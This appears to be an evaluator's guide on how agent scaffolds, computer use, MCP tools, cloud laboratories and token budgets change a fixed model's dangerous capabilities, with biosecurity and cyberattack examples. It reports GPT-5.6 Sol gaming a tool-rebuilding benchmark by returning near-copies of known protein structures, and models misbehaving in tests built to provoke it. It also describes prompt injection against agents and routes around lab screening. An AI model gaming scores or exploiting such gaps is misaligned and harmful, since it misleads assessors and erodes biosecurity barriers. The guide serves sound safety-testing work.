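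In OSWorld-MCP (October 2025), Jia and colleagues tested whether MCP tools help models that can already operate any program. They ran six models and one agent framework on 361 OSWorld tasks, first with only the 11 screen actions and then with a choice at every step between those actions and MCP tools. They collected 158 tools for seven common applications and normally showed the model only those for the application in use. Each run had a limit of 15 or 50 steps, and the scores are averages of three runs.

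| System | Finished, 15 steps: screen only → with tools | Finished, 50 steps: screen only → with tools | Average steps used at the 50-step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.4% → 15.8% | 13.9% → 14.8% | 30.5 → 37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% → 20.5% | 13.3% → 27.2% | 40.3 → 29.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.3% → 20.4% | 12.8% → 25.2% | 44.8 → 32.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.4% → 31.3% | 33.8% → 39.1% | 25.6 → 21.1 |
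| Seed1.5-VL | 27.9% → 32.0% | 34.0% → 38.4% | 23.8 → 23.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% → 35.3% | 40.1% → 43.3% | 24.7 → 20.1 |
| Agent-S2.5 (framework using o3) | 36.7% → 42.1% | 47.1% → 49.5% | 20.2 → 17.0 |

Tools raised every overall score, and all the systems except Qwen2.5-VL also needed fewer steps. The models that were worst at using the screen gained most. With tools, o3 did better in 15 steps than without them in 50. Claude 4 Sonnet, by contrast, gained more from extra steps than from tools. SkillAudit similarly found that skills helped weaker models more.

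The software around o3 made an even larger difference. Agent-S2.5 used o3 as its main model and added a second model to work out where on the screen to click. With 50 steps and no MCP tools, o3 scored 12.8% in the standard scaffold and 47.1% in Agent-S2.5. Much of the low score was apparently due to misplaced clicks, which a specialised model could fix. An assessor who had tested o3 alone and watched only for new tools would have missed this larger gain.

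The tools did not always help. On the 250 tasks where reviewers thought a tool would save effort, Qwen2.5-VL's score at 50 steps fell from 12.3% to 11.7%, and its average number of steps rose from 30.6 to 38.6. On the 111 other tasks, o3's score fell from 17.4% to 16.8%. Score differences this small may be due to chance, since shuffling the order of the tool descriptions alone changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score from 20.5% to 22.7%.

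The loss was clearer when the researchers showed Gemini all 158 tools at once. Its score at 15 steps dropped from 20.5% to 15.5%, which Jia and colleagues attribute to the length of the tool descriptions. A tester who connects every available MCP server may therefore get a weaker agent than a user who picks the right five. Combining tools was also hard. On tasks that called for four rounds of tool use, Claude 4 Sonnet finished none with the screen alone and 16.7% with tools.

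The gains may be larger than an ordinary user would get. The researchers made some of the tools by having o3 write programs to solve OSWorld tasks, then packaging the ones that worked. Reviewers removed any that suited only a single task, but some of the remaining tools were still derived from the test itself.

Newer models also leave less room for improvement on these tasks. Claude Fable 5 completes 86% of them with screen control alone, so tools could add at most 14 percentage points. Anyone repeating the comparison with a current model needs harder tasks, such as those in OSWorld 2.0.

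### OpenClaw

In early 2026 OpenClaw, an agent program from outside the major laboratories, connected existing models to people's computers and messages. XLANG Lab and collaborators group it with Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as agents that browse the web, manage files, run code and operate desktop applications for a user. Unlike those two, OpenClaw is open source, so anyone can change how it works.

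A model that its developer had tested before OpenClaw appeared could gain access to a browser, a desktop and someone's messages on the day a user installed the program, without retraining.

Unlike a typical test machine, a personal computer may also hold saved passwords, a signed-in email account and years of contacts. An agent that failed a test because it could not open an account may be able to use one that is already open. If the agent can read messages, an attacker can also send it text containing hidden commands, a technique called prompt injection. Anthropic included both prompt injection and malicious computer use in its safety tests of Claude Mythos 5.1.

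An outside program may also lack the protections in a developer's own product. OpenAI tested its models on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, using a generic scaffold without the checks its agent products normally include. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 22.0% of cases, and in 4.3% once OpenAI switched on its automatic review of the agent's actions. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 2.4% and 1.8%. An assessor who relies on the lower figure for Sol should check that the agents people use include that review.

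### What a tester should do

The first thing to find out is whether the tested configuration included control of a screen or browser. The word "browser" in a record does not settle this, since Example-4's browser was text-only. If the testers did include screen control, the record should also state:

- whether the model received screenshots, page structure or both
- the step limit, and how many failed runs reached it
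- which programs and signed-in accounts the machine had
- whether the agent could install software

The record should also state how testers accessed the model. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, warns that a familiar model name can conceal a switch to another model. Anthropic automatically sends many flagged cybersecurity requests for Claude Fable 5.2 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A tester who assessed Fable 5.2's cyberattack capabilities through ordinary access could therefore be partly measuring Opus 4.8.

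If the assessment was done without screen control, the tester should mark every conclusion that depended on a missing integration and check whether a person could do the same thing at a computer with no special software. If so, the missing integration no longer supports the conclusion, and the tester has to find out whether anything else does.

| Conclusion in the old assessment | What screen control changes | What might still stop the agent |
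|---|---|---|
| It cannot order materials, because no supplier offers a tool | It can fill in the supplier's web form | Identity checks, or no means of payment |
| It cannot send fraudulent email, because it has no email tool | It can use a webmail page | No account, or a person who approves each message |
| It cannot use a scanner that works only through menus | It can open the program and click through it | No right to install the program, or too little skill |
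| It cannot solve the task even with the right tool | Nothing directly | The model's own reasoning |

The obstacles in the last column need separate evidence. A supplier may not enforce its strict identity check, as OpenAI's chemistry tester found when a parcel arrived at a home address. If the only obstacle is the model's lack of skill, the tester should rerun the task with screen control and a generous step limit, then watch recordings of the failures. The tester should look especially for misplaced clicks, given how much Agent-S2.5 improved on o3 alone.

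Many laboratory instruments are controlled through ordinary computer programs, so a model that can operate a computer may also be able to control those instruments. An assessment may have assumed that it could not, because no tool connected the model to the equipment. Dong and colleagues list instrument control among the kinds of work that computer-use benchmarks now cover.

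## Accounting for laboratories that can be run remotely

An agent that can operate an instrument's software still needs access to an instrument, and cloud laboratories sell that access. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a cloud laboratory as an automated wet lab (one that handles liquids and biological samples) that customers run remotely through software, while robots carry out the experiments and return data.

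Assessors may conclude that a model adds little biological or chemical danger because its user has no equipment and has never worked at a laboratory bench. A cloud laboratory can supply the equipment and do the bench work. When Georgia Tech launched one in August 2026, B98.5 FM's *Georgia Tech launches new cloud lab aimed at speeding up research* (2026) reported that researchers would no longer have to spend weeks on site learning to use specialised equipment. The need for that training also helps stop untrained people with bad intentions.

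### How an order becomes a result

Each cloud laboratory offers a set of procedures. The Royal Society of Biology's *What are Cloud Labs?* lists sample preparation, DNA synthesis and imaging among those at Emerald Cloud Lab. A customer writes an order in the laboratory's own software, and machines do most of the remaining work. The Guardian reported that at Strateos, another cloud laboratory, magnetic conveyor belts carry samples to robot arms, which load them into the right workstation.

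The most detailed account of a language model placing such orders comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with a cloud laboratory in Boston. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe asking GPT-5 for a cheaper way to make a harmless fluorescent protein. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which replaces living cells with the extracted contents of bacteria. This method needs many ingredients in the right proportions, so it suits a laboratory that can test thousands of mixtures.

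| Stage | What happened | Who or what did it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Chose ingredients and amounts for 78 mixtures on each plate, a tray of 384 small wells | GPT-5 |
| Check | Rejected designs with impossible volumes, missing controls or unavailable ingredients | A validation program |
| Translation | Turned each design into a run of a procedure that Ginkgo's staff had already written | Software |
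| Preparation | Made the stock solutions and cell extract, and loaded them into the machines | People |
| Execution | Dispensed liquids, moved plates between instruments and kept them warm, usually for 20 hours | Robots |
| Measurement | Read the fluorescence of each well and calculated how much protein it held | Instruments and software |
| Next round | Interpreted the results, wrote a notebook entry and proposed new mixtures | GPT-5 |

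The team repeated this cycle for six rounds over six months and ran 480 plates, or about 580 including other runs. The cost of the protein fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous best of $698. Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental design errors. In one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, which left every well with only two sugars.

People did more than load the machines. In the first round, results from repeats of the same mixture varied widely, and Ginkgo's staff changed several stock solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately. They later improved the DNA and the cell extract and bought ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. The $422 figure comes from follow-up tests that people ran by hand in small tubes.

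The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when the researchers gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access and data-analysis software. In that round they also gave it much more detailed laboratory data and a paper describing the previous record, and they used the improved DNA and extract. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the tools.

People also did some tasks that GPT-5 might have been able to do. Smith and colleagues chose not to let it write the robots' procedures so that it would concentrate on the mixtures. The statement that "staff wrote all the protocols" therefore describes how the experiment was set up, and an assessor would need a separate test to find out whether a model could write them.

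### Other connections between models and equipment

In April 2023, soon after GPT-4's release, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, an agent based on GPT-4 that could search the web, read instrument manuals, run code and control a robot that dispenses liquids. *From Generalist to Specialist* (2024), a survey of language models in chemistry, credits it with designing, planning and performing experiments across six tasks. GPT-4 chose the steps, but people moved the plates between machines. The researchers also had help that an outsider with the same software would have lacked. According to the acknowledgements in their preprint, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023), other groups at the university provided chemicals and access to an instrument for analysing the products. Staff at Emerald Cloud Lab helped the researchers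 process the company's documentation.

By October 2026 an agent could take over some of the checking as well. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes agents that design molecules, plan experiments on a liquid-handling robot, read the results and revise their designs. Their software keeps a digital copy of the bench that tracks the robot's arm, the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips. Before sending a command, it checks for problems such as a collision or the wrong container. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a round in which the system identified some molecules as improvements. Control experiments showed that these molecules didn't really recognise their target, so the system changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Google calls this a research prototype, and its scientists still review the sequences,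 check the plans and supervise the robot.

Each of these projects needed specialists to connect a model to particular machines. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (August 2026) introduces a shared specification meant to reduce that work from weeks or months to hours or minutes. It covers any device with a programmable interface, including microscopes and robot arms, and agents built on any company's model can use it through standards such as MCP. So far, only a first group of laboratories and manufacturers can apply to use it, but Anthropic plans to make it open source. A model that was tested without any instruments could then gain access to many at once.

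### Designing what to order

A laboratory makes what the customer specifies, so a customer with a wrong design gets a useless product. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an AI agent's ability to design plasmids, small circles of DNA that biologists use to put genes into cells. The agent had web search and bioinformatics software, and had to find the right pieces of DNA in online databases, join them and save the complete sequence as a text file. AISI supplied the database reference for each piece in the easy version, while in the hard version the agent had to work out which pieces it needed and how to get them.

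AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that models could by then retrieve the pieces even from high-level instructions, but struggled to complete the whole design and sometimes joined the pieces in the wrong order. The tests covered models released up to October 2025. A later model or a purpose-built checking tool might prevent these assembly errors, so an assessor in late 2026 should retest before assuming that models still make them.

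AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for a difficult virology procedure. Those who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this as almost five times more likely, but odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a 54% success rate in the model group, which is less than three times the internet group's rate.

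In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), a study from RAND, a US research institute, Lee, Worland and colleagues tested seven agents on the specialised software that biologists use for design. They found that the agents could choose tools and begin to operate them, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. They recommended further tests of whether agents can produce good designs. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, warns that an agent and a biological tool together may have abilities that don't show up when testers examine each alone.

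### Rebuilding a tool that its developer has restricted

Some developers of biological AI tools keep them private or limit who can use them. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes tiers of access so that developers can check who uses a risky tool and oversee what they do with it. An assessor can't rely on these limits to keep a tool from a malicious user if the user's agent can build a copy.

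*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by AISI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested this with three tools. The simplest of them designs drug-like molecules. Its developer has never released the code, and the researchers withheld the tool's name for commercial reasons. ProteinMPNN, released in 2022, proposes amino-acid sequences that should fold into a given shape. RFdiffusion3, from 2025, generates new protein structures and is the most complex of the three.

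Each agent received the tool's original training data, or a close substitute if that was unavailable, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. It had 12 hours on one graphics processor and no internet connection. The researchers then scored the agent's version on one main measure and expressed the result as a percentage of the original tool's score. Each agent made three attempts under each condition.

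| Agent | Molecule designer, average: abstract → full paper | ProteinMPNN, average: abstract → full paper | RFdiffusion3, best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.6% → 100.7% | 101.0% → 109.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.8% → 99.5% | 82.1% → 90.5% | 105.3%, by copying |
| Kimi K3 | 100.7% → 99.2% | 87.1% → 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100.5% → 99.9% | 67.9% → 76.7% | 54.7% |

All four agents matched the molecule designer, and Opus 5 beat ProteinMPNN. An attempt cost an average of $12.73 for the molecule designer and $19.22 for ProteinMPNN, including computing. The copies weren't necessarily better tools overall, because the agents, unlike the original developers, had worked towards a single measure. For the molecule designer, that measure was only whether the output was a chemically valid molecule, not whether it would be useful.

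No model clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol got its high score with a program that looked up known protein structures and returned near-copies of them, so an assessor who read only the scores would have recorded a success. Almost all of Opus 5's best structures lacked a common structural element found in nearly all of RFdiffusion3's output.

The time limit may also have caused the failure. RFdiffusion3's own training code scored 0% when the researchers ran it for 12 hours on the same processor, while ProteinMPNN's code reached 89% in the same test. Someone with more computing power might therefore do better than these agents. The researchers also tried a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task, so its ability on it is unknown.

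The models may have seen ProteinMPNN's public code in training, so the ProteinMPNN result may partly reflect memory. An automated review found signs of remembered details in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts and 3 of the 24 molecule designer attempts. The molecule designer is therefore the closer match to a restricted tool, although it was also the easiest to copy.

Keeping a tool's code private may not be enough to restrict access to it. Withholding details of the method may not help much either. Giving the agents the full paper raised their average score on ProteinMPNN from 84.5% to 92.2% and made almost no difference on the molecule designer. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that a tool someone can reverse-engineer from public information may escape the safeguards against its misuse. Because Kimi K3's weights are public, a company can't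 prevent this by blocking requests to rebuild such tools in its own product.

Training data may be easier to control. The agents in this study were given ready-made data, so the results don't show what they would have achieved without it. Muthupandiyan and colleagues therefore recommend more work on controlling access to dangerous data. A companion study by AISI found that removing such data from the training of open-weight protein models was effective, but that further training might undo the protection. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black raise the same concern in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* about agents that modify existing biological tools as well as build new ones.

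### How much of the barrier remains

Together, these results suggest that a person could get the design from an agent, and the equipment and practical work from a remote laboratory. People who doubt that this is a serious danger today point out that these laboratories are few and expensive, offer a narrow range of services and screen their customers, and that laboratory work still takes skill.

*No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, an essay written soon after the Ginkgo results, names only three main services open to outside scientists: Emerald, Strateos and Ginkgo. RAND's 2025 study of cloud laboratories identified 15 organisations worldwide, but according to the essay, most of them appeared to run their laboratories for internal use.

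Contracts with Emerald reportedly start above $250,000 a year. That price rules out nearly all lone amateurs, but it wouldn't stop a well-funded group or someone whose employer already has an account. A basic liquid-handling robot costs about $16,000, although its owner also needs a laboratory and enough knowledge to run it.

Menus are a stronger obstacle. According to the essay, customers usually need help from the provider's staff to set up a new procedure, and the effort is worthwhile mainly for work they will repeat many times. The Ginkgo project, for example, ran one procedure thousands of times. Much of the biology that could be misused involves unusual procedures on a small scale, so the essay is more worried about contract research organisations, where human staff carry out experiments for clients. These firms also supply skilled staff, so the limits of menus don't justify an assessment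 that counted lack of skill as a barrier. An agent that can use email and fill in web forms could help a client deal with such a firm.

Screening may stop an order even if the customer can afford it. A laboratory can check who the customer is, compare requested DNA with known dangerous sequences and examine the proposed procedure. The essay predicts that providers will question suspicious requests, but it also calls for common standards and laws so that a customer rejected by one company can't simply go to another. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that matching against known sequences would miss new designs, and that screening at cloud laboratories may not be enough if customers can use unregulated equipment elsewhere. Benchtop DNA synthesisers are one example of such equipment. RAND has tested whether agents can design DNA for these machines and found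 that they can, according to the title of one summary, *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026).

A 2025 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes cloud laboratories as a challenge for export controls. A customer abroad can use an instrument remotely without anyone shipping it across a border.

The last obstacle is tacit skill, the know-how that people gain from laboratory work and find hard to put into words. Robots can do the precise handling, but experiments still require noticing that a solution has gone cloudy or that repeated measurements disagree. In Ginkgo's first round, GPT-5 detected the disagreement and people fixed the solutions. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes automated laboratories that still depend on people for repairs, which some now do remotely.

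People have also blamed a lack of tacit skill for failures that had another cause. In a 2025 trial by the research group Active Site, language models did not give novices a clear advantage in the laboratory. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. Models from 2026 were more accurate. Transformer also quotes AISI's finding that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. An assessment that cites the 2025 trial as proof of a lasting skill barrier should therefore be reviewed, even if no cloud laboratory would accept the work.

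The evidence so far supports a limited change to older assessments. Cloud laboratories have lowered the barrier for people with money or institutional backing who want to run a standard procedure many times, but much less for an amateur with an unusual procedure and no account. The Model Hardware Standard could narrow that difference by making equipment easier to connect, but it doesn't supply materials or get a provider to accept an order.

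### A check for testers

The tester should find the sentence in the old assessment that explains why the user would fail, and identify the barriers it relies on. Many such sentences combine several. For example, "A novice could not do this in practice" might refer to equipment, skill, software or advice, and the tester should check each one separately.

- **Equipment:** Does any cloud laboratory or contract firm offer the type of instrument to the type of customer the assessment had in mind? The tester should record the price and the conditions for opening an account.
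- **Practical skill:** Is the procedure already on a provider's menu? If staff would have to develop it, the barrier now depends on what they would ask and whether they would refuse.
- **A restricted design tool:** Has anyone published a description of it, and can outsiders get suitable training data? If so, the testers can have a coding agent try to rebuild a harmless tool of similar complexity.
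- **Good advice:** Which model gave the advice in the original trial? If a better one is now available, the old failure rate no longer applies.

When a service supplies the missing part, screening may be the only barrier left, so the tester needs evidence that the screening works. A provider's written policy is weak evidence because staff may not apply it, as the parcel sent to OpenAI's chemistry tester suggests. If the provider's management knows in advance, a tester can order a harmless procedure while posing as a customer who should fail the checks. The tester should note in the assessment record whether anyone stopped the order and at what point.

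## Measuring what a scaffold or tool adds to an unchanged model

A registry can reveal that a new network scanner exists, but not how many more attacks a model would complete with it. To find out, testers run the same model on the same tasks with and without the new part:

1. Keep the model snapshot, its reasoning setting, the tasks and the scoring program the same throughout.
2. Change one part of the configuration, for example by adding a tool or replacing the scaffold.
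3. Give both versions the same limits on tokens, time and attempts.
4. Fix faults in both versions on practice tasks, then run them on tasks that nobody used for the repairs.
5. Repeat every task several times, because an agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next.
6. Report the difference in success rate with its uncertainty, and the tokens each version used.

The fourth step follows METR's advice to improve an agent on a separate development set. Without one, testers may tune the new version to the tasks used to evaluate it. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also recommends a small pilot study. AISI's researchers report changes that didn't help so that colleagues don't try them again.

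Replacing a whole scaffold changes many things at once. *MedicalHarness* (2026) compared scaffolds on medical tasks, using the same model, tasks, deadline and limit on how much text the model could take in. It ran each scaffold as released, with its own prompts and retry rules, so the results show which package does better but not which part is responsible. For an outside product that people install whole, an assessor usually only needs to know which package does better.

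Unplanned differences are a bigger problem. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) planned to give three scaffolds the same tools, but the simplest one ran with a different web tool and no text editor. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with that scaffold therefore also measures the effect of the tools.

### A worked example

Suppose the testers of Example-4, the invented model, want to measure what the volunteer's scanner adds, now that cheaper tokens let an attacker afford 20 million per attempt instead of 2 million. A hasty tester would connect the scanner, allow the larger budget and compare the result with the old score. These testers run all four combinations, with ten attempts at each of the 20 tasks, and get the following invented success rates:

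| | 2 million tokens | 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without the scanner | 8% | 17% |
| With the scanner | 9% | 23% |

The scanner and the larger budget together add 15 percentage points (8% to 23%). The larger budget alone adds 9 points and the scanner alone adds 1, so it would be wrong to credit the scanner with the whole gain. The other 5 points appear only when the agent has both, because the scanner's long output uses up a small budget.

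At the larger budget the scanner adds 6 points, but this figure is uncertain. To estimate the uncertainty, the testers subtract each task's success rate without the scanner from its rate with it, which gives 20 differences. Comparing each task with itself removes the effect of some tasks being harder than others. If the differences have a standard deviation of 16 points, the standard error of their average is

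16 / √20 ≈ 3.6 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends about 2.1 standard errors either way, from −1.5 to 13.5 points. The result isn't statistically significant, but reporting that the scanner makes no difference would be a mistake, because the data are also consistent with a gain of 13 points. More attempts at the same 20 tasks would reduce only the uncertainty from random variation within each task. With 80 tasks and the same standard deviation, the interval would shrink to about 3.6 points either way.

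The average success rate is better for detecting small changes. The testers should also count how many tasks the agent solves at least once in five attempts, because the developer set its threshold in those terms.

### Gains that come from the budget

Some web agents have an extra module that records useful procedures as the agent works and supplies them in later tasks. Published comparisons rarely count the tokens this module uses. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) compared agents using three such modules with a plain agent. The agents with modules could take up to 10 steps per task, while the plain agent could take up to 15 so that it had a similar token budget. Each agent made three attempts at 655 tasks across four simulated websites.

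| Agent | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen 3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 15 steps | 44.8% (74,000 tokens) | 32.7% (90,000) | 42.1% (96,000) |
| With Agent Workflow Memory | 39.3% (99,000) | 27.0% (89,000) | 38.0% (115,000) |
| With Agent Skill Induction | 41.0% (107,000) | 29.0% (100,000) | 40.2% (126,000) |
| With ReasoningBank | 39.3% (83,000) | 24.6% (81,000) | 37.0% (102,000) |

The plain agent had the best average score with every model. The extra steps may not explain its whole lead, because the researchers also removed duplicated text from the web pages it read.

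A similar problem affects systems in which several copies of a model debate an answer. *Debate or Vote* (2025) found that debate beat a single agent but did not reliably beat a majority vote among the copies. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) averaged that study's results over 14 pairings of model and test. A single run scored 67.0%, a debate among five copies 71.5%, and a vote on the five answers the copies gave before debating 74.7%. Debate therefore looks 4.5 points better than a single agent, but about 3 points worse than voting without debate.

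Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a rule for when evaluators can't match budgets exactly. If the simpler system had at least as much of a resource and still did worse, a shortage of that resource can't explain the result. If it had no more and did at least as well, the comparison gives no reason to credit the extra part with a gain. Any other result is inconclusive. By this rule, the three modules showed no gain with Gemini or Qwen, where the plain agent used fewer tokens than each of them. With GPT-5.4-mini, the plain agent used slightly more tokens than Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, so those two comparisons are inconclusive.

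Testers should set the same limits in advance for runs with and without the scaffold or tool, and treat the number of tokens spent as an outcome. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a study of scaffolds for puzzle games, found that higher-scoring scaffolds also cost more to run. The extra computation may have improved the scores, but an agent that reaches more levels also plays more of the game, which can raise the cost.

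The total gain from a new product matters to an assessor because it helps an attacker whatever its source. An assessor who also knows the source can identify what else could produce the gain. If most of it comes from a larger token budget, people without the product can get that part by spending more, and the next fall in token prices will let others afford it.

### Scores as curves

The best way to separate a scaffold's effect from that of the token budget is to test the model with and without the scaffold at several budgets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the budget's effect alone by keeping one simple scaffold and giving six models far more tokens than testers usually allow. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics.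 It added only 0.3 points on both HealthBench, a medical test, and SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, although testers already allow up to 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro.

These gains depend on someone being able to recognise a right answer. The agents could submit many answers, and a task counted as solved if any was correct. In half the runs, the agent also learned whether each answer was right. An attacker breaking into a computer can usually tell when an attempt has worked, but someone designing a new molecule may need a laboratory test to find out.

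Giving an unchanged model a larger token budget greatly improves its performance on cyberattacks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in working time for a skilled person) that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours. On two simulated networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the person running the agent needed no technical skill to achieve this.

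Time can take the place of tokens on the horizontal axis. In July 2026 ByteDance Seed, the AI research arm of the Chinese company ByteDance, published *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 long tasks in science, software, mathematics, office work and games. Five models worked on each task for 12 hours, three times over. They could test their own work and also submit it to a judging program that returned a score or other feedback. The average of the best scores so far closely followed an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic time scale:

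score after *t* hours = *M* / (1 + (*h* / *t*)^*b*)

Here *M* is the score the curve levels off at, *h* is the number of hours it takes to reach half of *M*, and *b* sets how steeply the score rises around that point. If *M* is 60, *h* is 4 and *b* is 1, the agent scores 30 after 4 hours, 45 after 12 and 54 after 36. A tester who stopped after 4 hours would record only half the score the agent would approach with more time.

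The curve can also forecast later scores. When the researchers fitted it to the first 6.5 hours, it predicted average scores up to 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point for all five models. The same shape fitted 28-hour runs on 80 tasks and 72-hour runs on 18, although the longest runs included only two models.

The smoothness comes from averaging many tasks. On single tasks, progress often stalled for hours and then jumped. A forecast could therefore be accurate for the whole set and still miss a breakthrough on the task an assessor cares about. Agents that kept working also did better than agents that repeatedly started afresh, so extra attempts don't substitute for extra hours.

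*EdgeBench*'s formula helps explain what a scaffold can change, although the paper doesn't compare scaffolds on the same model. Suppose a new scaffold halves *h* from 4 hours to 2 and leaves *M* at 60. The agent then scores 40 instead of 30 after 4 hours, but 57 instead of 54 after 36 hours, so a patient attacker gains little from the scaffold. A scaffold that raises *M* would help that attacker much more. An evaluator who tests at only one time limit can't determine whether a scaffold lowered *h* or raised *M*.

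### Compute-equivalent gain

Percentage points are hard to compare across tests. Ten points on a mathematics exam and ten points on a hacking test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, suggested a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training computing would give the same improvement. They calculate it in four steps:

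1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computing *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure its score with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the amount of computing *C*′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach that second score.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

Suppose a model scores 40% alone and 47% with a calculator. If a larger model from the same family scores 47% without a calculator and took five times as much compute to train, the calculator's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

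Often no model of the right size exists, so evaluators have to estimate *C*′ from a trend. If scores rise by *s* points for every tenfold increase in training compute, an enhancement worth *g* points has a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(*g*/*s*). With *g* = 7 and *s* = 10, the gain is about 5. On a test where scores rise by only 5 points per tenfold increase, the same 7 points would give a gain of about 25. A large value can therefore mean either that the enhancement is powerful or that extra training compute raises scores on that task only slightly.

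Davidson and colleagues worked from published results, without running new experiments, and mostly calculated minimum values for the gain. One of the models they covered was Toolformer, which has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing, so the gain on those tests was at least 20. On translation the gain was about 1, meaning no improvement, even though Toolformer had a translation tool.

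They sorted post-training enhancements into five kinds. The table gives an example of each, its one-time cost as a share of the original training cost, and its running cost as a multiple of the model's usual running cost.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
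| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores and compares several lines of action | More than 10 on short programming problems | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among solutions | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
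| Better training data | A small model learns from a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements studied improved performance as much as using over 5 times the training compute would, and some as much as using over 20 times. Epoch AI's summary puts the typical benefit at 5 to 20 times the training compute, for less than 1% of the training cost. That figure covers only the one-time cost of preparing the model, and some methods are cheap to develop but expensive to use (see the last column). The estimates also exclude labor costs.

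Several of these 2023 gains were not measured on an unchanged model, because adding tools or training data often involved further training. Toolformer also came from a different model family than GPT-3, so differences in their training may explain part of the result. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning in newer models. They did not know how gains change as models grow, or how much several enhancements would add when combined.

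The measure also fails when a tool lets a model do something it couldn't do at all before, which may be when an assessor needs the measure most. A model that only produces text can't order a chemical however much computing goes into training it, so no value of *C*′ exists for a tool that places orders. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many scaffolds for this reason. For a new connection to the outside world, a tester should report which tasks have become possible, with their success rates. The measure is more useful for comparing improvements to something the model could already do, and for working out how much room to leave for later improvements.

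### What testers have achieved themselves

In March 2024 METR published an experiment that separated a developer's improvements from those of outside testers. It used 195 fairly easy agent tasks in 12 groups, including repairing a faulty server, building a small website and answering research questions. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task.

METR first put three versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold, which could run commands and Python. The raw model, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, succeeded on 5% of tasks. The June 2023 version succeeded on 30%, a gain of 26 percentage points when calculated from unrounded scores. This gain was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

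METR then kept the June version of the model and improved the scaffold around it. The testers changed the message format, added tools for browsing and editing files, and rewrote the prompts. In the final scaffold, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model that had learned from 8,947 human ratings chose among them. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The final scaffold used about twice as many tokens for the same number of steps, because the second model had to read everything as well. The extra token use probably didn't limit its score, since the agents' scores had levelled off by 500,000 tokens.

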